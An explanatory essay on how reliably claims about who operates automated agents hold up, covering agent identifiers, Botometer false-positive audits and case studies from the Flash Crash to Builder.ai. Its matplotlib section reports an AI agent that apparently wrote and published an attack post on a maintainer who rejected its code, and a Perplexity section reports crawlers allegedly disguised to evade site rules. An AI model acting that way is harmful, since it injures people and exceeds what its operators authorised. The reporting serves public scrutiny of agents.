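An identifier could settle some questions about who was acting that can be answered only roughly from behavioural fingerprints. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's 2024 summary of a proposal by researchers at several institutions, suggests that companies running agents attach a unique ID to each agent's dealings with others. A bank that received a payment request would then know that an agent had sent it, and perhaps which security standards the agent met. The companies would also keep activity logs, which investigators could consult after an incident.

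The scheme works best when a company runs the agent for its customers. People who run agents on their own computers can leave the identifier off, although a bank could refuse requests that lack a valid signature. Chan also warns that the logs would reveal a lot about users, and that shutting out agents from unapproved companies could lock people into services that do not suit them. A compromise would be to require identifiers only in areas such as finance and law, or to record which tool an agent used but not the details.

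Cryptography can also establish which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. This would give a customer much stronger evidence than a fingerprinting test like LIDAR. But Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times, so proving every action of a busy agent would take a great deal of extra computation.

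### A faithful record is not an explanation

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, distinguishes several achievements that people often confuse. A faithful record lists what the agent did. A description of the policy summarises that behaviour as rules, such as "push left when the pole leans left". An explanation gives the reason for a particular decision. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For instance, an auditor can replay recorded actions in the same environment and confirm that they lead to the recorded results, but cannot tell from the replay whether the record keeper was honest.

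Liu tested the distinction on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with eight agents trained separately on each. The records passed the replay check. Liu then derived a set of rules from each agent's behaviour. Of all the rules derived for a typical pair of agents, 56% appeared in both sets. In situations they had not met before, the two agents chose the same action 51.4% of the time, no more often than chance would predict, although an auditor might expect agents with that many rules in common to act alike.

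## How often public claims about automated agents prove wrong

Some public claims about automated agents have held up and others have proved wrong, but nobody seems to have measured how often each happens. Journalists, researchers, regulators and rival companies announce that an account is a bot, that one trading program caused a crash, or that a company's AI is really human workers. Most people who make such claims have no verified log and cannot rerun the agent.

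### What a true error rate would need

To measure the error rate, a researcher would have to fix the list of claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list might contain every claim that ten chosen news outlets publish next year about who or what operates a particular account. The researcher would also need a rule for which claims count as confident, such as counting only headlines that state the conclusion without "may" or "alleged". Judging each claim would then usually require the operator's records, the program's code, an admission or a court's findings, because a second outsider could easily repeat the first one's mistake.

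No published study appears to meet these conditions. The main obstacle is probably the need for later evidence, which most claims never get. Suppose that after three years, 50 of 200 listed claims have held up, 30 have proved wrong and 120 remain unresolved. Of the resolved claims, 37.5% were wrong. But the error rate for the whole list is only partially identified, and could be anywhere from 15%, if every unresolved claim is right, to 75%, if every one is wrong.

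The researcher could narrow this range by investigating 40 of the unresolved claims, chosen at random. If 10 of the 40 turned out to be wrong, the estimate for the whole list would be 30%, give or take about 7 percentage points. This works only if the researcher can settle all 40, and many claims would require records that the operator has no reason to hand over.

### Audits of a bot detector

The closest measurements of this error rate come from audits of Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 by how automated they looked. Many researchers chose a threshold, counted every account above it as a bot and published the total. Such a total is a public claim that thousands of accounts are automated, and critics can check it by looking at the accounts.

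Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts. The sample included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores daily for three months in 2019. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the developers' estimate for Twitter, and applied a strict threshold of 0.76 from an earlier German study.

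At that threshold, 41% of the accounts flagged as bots belonged to people, and the tool missed about 80% of the real bots. These figures imply that the tool flagged about 2.5% of the people, who made up a large share of the flagged accounts because they far outnumbered bots. Twitter estimated that bots were about 5% of its daily users, although Varol (2022) notes in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that this estimate relied on Twitter's own criteria. If 5% of accounts were bots and the tool's error rates stayed the same, about 70% of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

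An account's classification could also depend on the day. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots from the main list scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found automation in one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter. Most of the others had simply been inactive.

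*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) examined the accounts that published studies count as bots. A German study had reported that bots made up 9.9% of the Twitter followers of the country's main parties. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They then inspected every 2,500th account on the list and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had only ever posted one tweet, which was enough to give a new account a Botometer score close to the maximum.

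Another team, which had studied tweets about vaccines, gave Gallwitz and Kreil its list of 197,971 supposed bots. Their sample from this list included a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Kampala and a Wisconsin farming newspaper. They also cite two other teams that checked Botometer's results by hand:

| Accounts studied | Flagged accounts checked | Judged to be false alarms |
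|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 109 |
| Accounts tweeting about vaccines | 121 | 116 |
| Users in a debate about masks | 29 | 29 |
| Users with opinions on COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 67 |

Only the mask study gives a direct false positive rate for ordinary users, because its researchers checked 500 random accounts, whether or not Botometer had flagged them. They found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29 of the accounts, or 5.8%. Among groups of known people, the rate varied widely. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the tool misclassified 47% of members of Congress as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% a year later. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added those accounts to the training data. In May 2019 the tool still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

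Gallwitz and Kreil's hand checks have limits too. Of the 132 accounts they took from the vaccine list, 11 no longer existed. Even if all 11 had been bots, 88% of the 132 would have been false alarms. Finding no bots among 109 party followers is also compatible with a true share of up to 2.7%, or about 7,300 bots in the full list. A well-disguised bot could also pass a human inspection.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues, some of whom developed Botometer, raised several objections in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). One was that public figures, whose accounts are often run by staff, do not represent ordinary users. This is a fair criticism of the tests on Congress and Nobel laureates, but it does not affect the checks in the table.

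They also accused Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their definition of a bot as they went along, for instance by counting accounts as human even if they automatically repost from other apps. The definition matters because Botometer's developers count partly automated accounts as bots. But Gallwitz and Kreil mention only eight party followers who had posted through Facebook, Instagram or a game app. Even if all eight counted as bots, 101 of the 109 would still be false alarms.

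The third objection is stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil tested one tool, and no methods that look for groups of accounts acting together, but declared the whole field "fundamentally flawed". Cresci and colleagues nevertheless agree that bot detection is nowhere near solved, and recommend always checking some results by hand.

Later work on other detectors found a similar weakness. MIT Sloan describes a study in which a simple off-the-shelf model told bots from people with 99% accuracy on the data set it was trained on. On a different data set, such models were not necessarily much better than guessing. Cresci and colleagues object that the study covered only detectors trained on labelled examples, a type already known to perform badly on new data. But a public claim based on one of those detectors would have had the same problem.

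### When people make the accusation

Most accusations that someone is a bot don't involve a detector. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) found more than nine million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that made this accusation. They concluded that people mostly used the word "bot" to dehumanize opponents, and warned other researchers not to treat the accusations as labels.

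Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, had access to the company's internal data and checked accounts that other users had called bots. According to an interview on Twitter's blog, he received a daily sample of tweets dismissing someone with a phrase like "Whatever, bot". He examined the accused accounts one by one for several weeks and found no bots. This is only an anecdote, though Roth was unusually well informed, because the interview gives no sample size and Twitter had an interest in playing down its bot problem.

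People also do poorly at identifying bots in experiments. Participants in a University of Notre Dame study of political discussions misidentified AI bots 58% of the time, according to OECD's *AI Bots Deceive Social Media Users in Political Discourse, Study Finds* (2024).

Suspicion seems to be more informative when several people share it. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed 1.18 million account lookups on Botometer by members of the public. For 801 accounts, at least five people looked up the account on the same day. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of these accounts, compared with 12.1% of 5,000 other accounts that people had looked up. The odds of suspension were still 2.3 times as high after Elmas adjusted for differences such as bot scores and follower counts.

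However, platforms also suspend people, and most of the 801 accounts were not suspended. Elon Musk's account drew the most suspicion in a single day. In August 2022, 217 people checked it while he was fighting Twitter in court over the number of bots on the platform.

### Nine well-known claims

The table lists prominent claims about particular agents or companies. They are not a random sample, so the proportion that failed would not show how often claims in general fail.

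| Claim | Evidence at the time | What emerged later | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund's selling program set off the Flash Crash (2010) | Exchange records | Charges against a spoofer, then conflicting studies | Disputed |
| Navinder Sarao's spoofing contributed to the crash (2015) | Order log, emails about his software | He admitted spoofing; researchers doubted that it caused the crash | Spoofing upheld, cause disputed |
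| Software was buying huge amounts of bitcoin on Mt. Gox (2014) | Leaked trade log | The chief executive admitted it in court | Upheld |
| Almost no real women used Ashley Madison (2015) | Leaked database | The reporter had misread the data | Refuted |
| Ashley Madison used tens of thousands of female bots (2015) | Leaked database and code | The company admitted using bots | Upheld |
| Far more than 5% of Twitter's users were bots (2022) | Musk's public estimates | Musk bought Twitter before any trial | Disputed |
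| Builder.ai's AI was 700 engineers (2025) | Posts and news reports after its collapse | Former engineers contradicted it | Refuted |
| Perplexity disguised its web crawlers (2025) | Trap websites, traffic records | Perplexity challenged the attribution and the term "crawler" | Disputed |
| An AI agent attacked a programmer on its own initiative (2026) | Public posts and their timing | The operator described how it ran | Upheld, if the operator is truthful |

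### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points and then recovered much of the loss. CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at $1 trillion. Regulators soon noticed a firm that had sold E-mini futures without buying any between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, they were satisfied that the firm was hedging. The press identified the firm as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

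The official report came out that autumn. The firm had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

In the regulators' account, that rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the trading volume and therefore the program's sales target. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts in one minute to 100,000 in another, the target for the following minute would rise from 1,800 to 9,000, even if investors' demand for the contracts had not grown.

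People drew different conclusions from the same report. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* presented the program as the cause of the crash. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed out that bad news from Europe had already made markets nervous and buyers scarce. Anyone including this case in an error rate would first have to decide which of these claims to count.

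Objections followed quickly. The futures exchange, CME, said that the firm's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling, and that more than half of them had traded while prices were recovering. The data company Nanex obtained the firm's trades and argued that the selling program had mostly waited for buyers to come to it. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants rejected the official explanation. The critics disputed the program's effect on the market rather than its policy, which investigators had described precisely.

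In April 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the 2010 flash crash, his software kept large sell orders just above the market price for over two hours. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders. The software changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. None of them traded, so they would not appear in a log of completed trades. The 2010 report on the crash had not mentioned spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) as a cause.

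Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. His plea is strong evidence of his intent but much weaker evidence of what caused the crash. He had switched the software off at about 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the flash crash of May 2010. In 2011 David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that trading had been dangerously one-sided for hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that their measure had peaked only after the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen stressed a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally links S&P 500 futures to a fund tracking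 the same index.

In 2017, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the charges against Sarao and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' original account of a nervous market and a badly executed sale, and their simulation could produce a crash without any spoofing. This makes the regulators' account more credible but does not prove it, because a simulation can show only that the fund's selling could have been enough to cause the crash. Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the fund's sale, the way Anthropic reran its models' attacks with different evidence.

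### Claims based on leaked records

Mt. Gox was the world's largest bitcoin exchange until shortly before it collapsed in February 2014. Someone then leaked a log of its trades that included internal account numbers, which the public price feed had left out. In May an anonymous analyst published *The Willy Report*, which traced a long series of purchases to a few accounts. For weeks, these accounts had bought 10 to 20 bitcoins every few minutes, day and night. Each stopped after spending about $2.5 million, and a new one took over. The analyst concluded that a bot was buying the coins, probably with the exchange's involvement.

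The exchange's chief executive, Mark Karpelès, admitted at his trial in Tokyo in 2017 that he had run the program. People had found the bot from the log, but they needed his testimony to establish who operated it and why. The bot's effect on prices is less certain. Neil Gandal and colleagues estimated in 2018 that suspicious accounts had acquired about 600,000 bitcoins, and argued that these purchases had probably driven the price from around $150 to over $1,000 in two months. Karpelès maintained that the trading was legal. In 2019 the court convicted him of falsifying records but acquitted him of embezzlement.

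In August 2015 hackers published the user database of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people. Annalee Newitz, a journalist at Gizmodo, concluded that the site had almost no active female users, because one field in the database seemed to show that about 20 million men but only 1,492 women had ever checked their messages. Readers objected, and within a week Newitz had studied the site's leaked code and published a correction. The field recorded when the company's bots had last contacted a user, not the user's own activity.

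The same numbers therefore supported a different claim, that the company had sent bots to about 20 million men and almost no women. The leaked data listed over 70,000 female bots and 43 male ones. In 2016 the company's new managers admitted that it had used bots posing as women. Newitz had the complete record from the start but misread it because the database contained no explanation of the field.

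### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at about $1.5 billion, sold an AI assistant called Natasha that supposedly made building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. After the company collapsed in May 2025, many outlets reported that Natasha had been a fraud. People Matters' *AI fraud*, for example, stated that 700 engineers in India had written the code by hand while customers believed an AI was writing it.

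In June, Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #137* that Builder.ai had not faked its AI with 700 engineers, and argued that building a system in which hundreds of developers pretended to be an AI would have been silly in 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* based the correction on interviews with several former employees. They may want to protect their reputations, but they knew how the product worked, and the outlets that repeated the story offered no comparable evidence.

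Measuring the assistant's response times could have raised doubts about the accusation sooner, because a language model can produce a page of code in seconds, while an engineer would need much longer. A weaker version of the accusation is true. Builder.ai employed many human developers to build its customers' apps, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the company exaggerated its use of AI.

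### Cloudflare and Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around websites' instructions, according to Contrary Research. For its main evidence, Cloudflare created new websites that no search engine had listed and instructed all automated visitors to stay away. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. Some of the visits came from software that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this software made three to six million requests a day across the sites Cloudflare protects.

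Perplexity replied that it had fetched the pages to answer a user's question, which it did not consider crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would make Cloudflare's total at least 65 times too high.

The experiment is good evidence that something acting for Perplexity visited the trap sites, because there was almost no other way to learn what they contained. It does not show who sent the millions of other requests, though BrowserBase's customer records could. The dispute is also about whether a visit on a user's behalf counts as crawling, which no records could settle.

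### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh said in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, that an AI agent had written and published the post autonomously.

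The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that the account seemed to be running on OpenClaw, the harness that many Moltbook agents used. The clues included the style of the code change and a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, which a person could easily have faked. 404 Media more cautiously called the account an "alleged AI agent" and mentioned that humans were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. It also reported that the technology site Ars Technica had withdrawn an article about the attack because it contained quotations invented by an AI.

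Shambaugh then looked at the timing. The account had been active almost continuously for 59 hours, and the attack appeared about eight hours into that stretch. Such long activity is strong evidence that software was running the account, since nobody works for 59 hours without a break. It is weaker evidence that the agent decided to write the blog post itself, because its operator could have asked for that one post and left the agent to do everything else.

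The operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder reports that the operator claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which included having strong opinions and pushing back against intimidation. If this account is true, the agent chose its target and wrote the attack without being asked, but the operator had encouraged its combative manner. An operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to tell the same story, and only the full record of prompts could rule out such an order.

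### What changed the verdicts

Insiders supplied the information that settled most of the resolved claims. Karpelès and Ashley Madison's managers made admissions, former engineers contradicted the story about Builder.ai, and leaked code showed that Newitz had misread the database. Records of behaviour had often suggested the right answer earlier, as at Mt. Gox, but they rarely established who was responsible or what that person intended. Sarao's case needed both his order log, which showed thousands of cancellations, and his emails to programmers, which helped show why he wanted them.

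Settling the open disputes would take different kinds of evidence. A random sample of Twitter accounts, with enough internal data to judge each one, could have tested Musk's estimate. Researchers might still disagree about the Flash Crash even with more data, because they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Even investigators with full access may change their conclusions, as Anthropic did with its explanation of the 2026 test incidents.

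### Which claims get checked

Nobody can estimate an error rate from famous cases like these because people don't check and remember all claims equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Debunkings make good stories, so the public might hear about half of the wrong claims but hear confirmation of only 5% of the correct ones. It would then know of 50 wrong claims and 45 correct ones, and the error rate would appear to be 53% when it is actually 10%.

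The bias can also make the apparent error rate too low. If the public hears about only 2% of the wrong claims, it will learn of two errors and 45 successes, an apparent error rate of about 4%. This may be closer to what happens with accusations against ordinary people. Someone called a bot on Twitter has no newsroom to demand a correction on their behalf and no easy way to prove the accusation false. Probably few of the nine million accusations that Assenmacher and colleagues found were ever properly checked.

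Even prominent claims about bots can go unexamined. Elmas recounts that in October 2022 Musk asked his Twitter followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine and blamed a "bot attack" when the vote went against him. He gained access to data that could have confirmed or refuted this when he bought the company later that month, but no public audit of the vote followed.

When someone checks a suspicion, the answer is often more complicated than right or wrong. During the 2022 trial between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, each side accused the other of employing large numbers of fake fans. Columbia Journalism Review reports an estimate by Cyabra, a bot-tracking company, that almost 95% of the accounts supporting Depp belonged to real people. That refutes the broad accusation if Cyabra's detector is accurate, but the detector would need an audit like Botometer's.

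A better check covers a whole field instead of one suspicious case. Many researchers feared that AI agents were filling in online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that looked for them on several survey platforms and found very little evidence on nearly all of them. The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the responses seemed to come from bots. Even these were probably old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions. Someone who had examined only Mechanical Turk could have concluded that AI agents were common in online surveys, and would probably have been wrong about both how common bots were and what kind of software they were.
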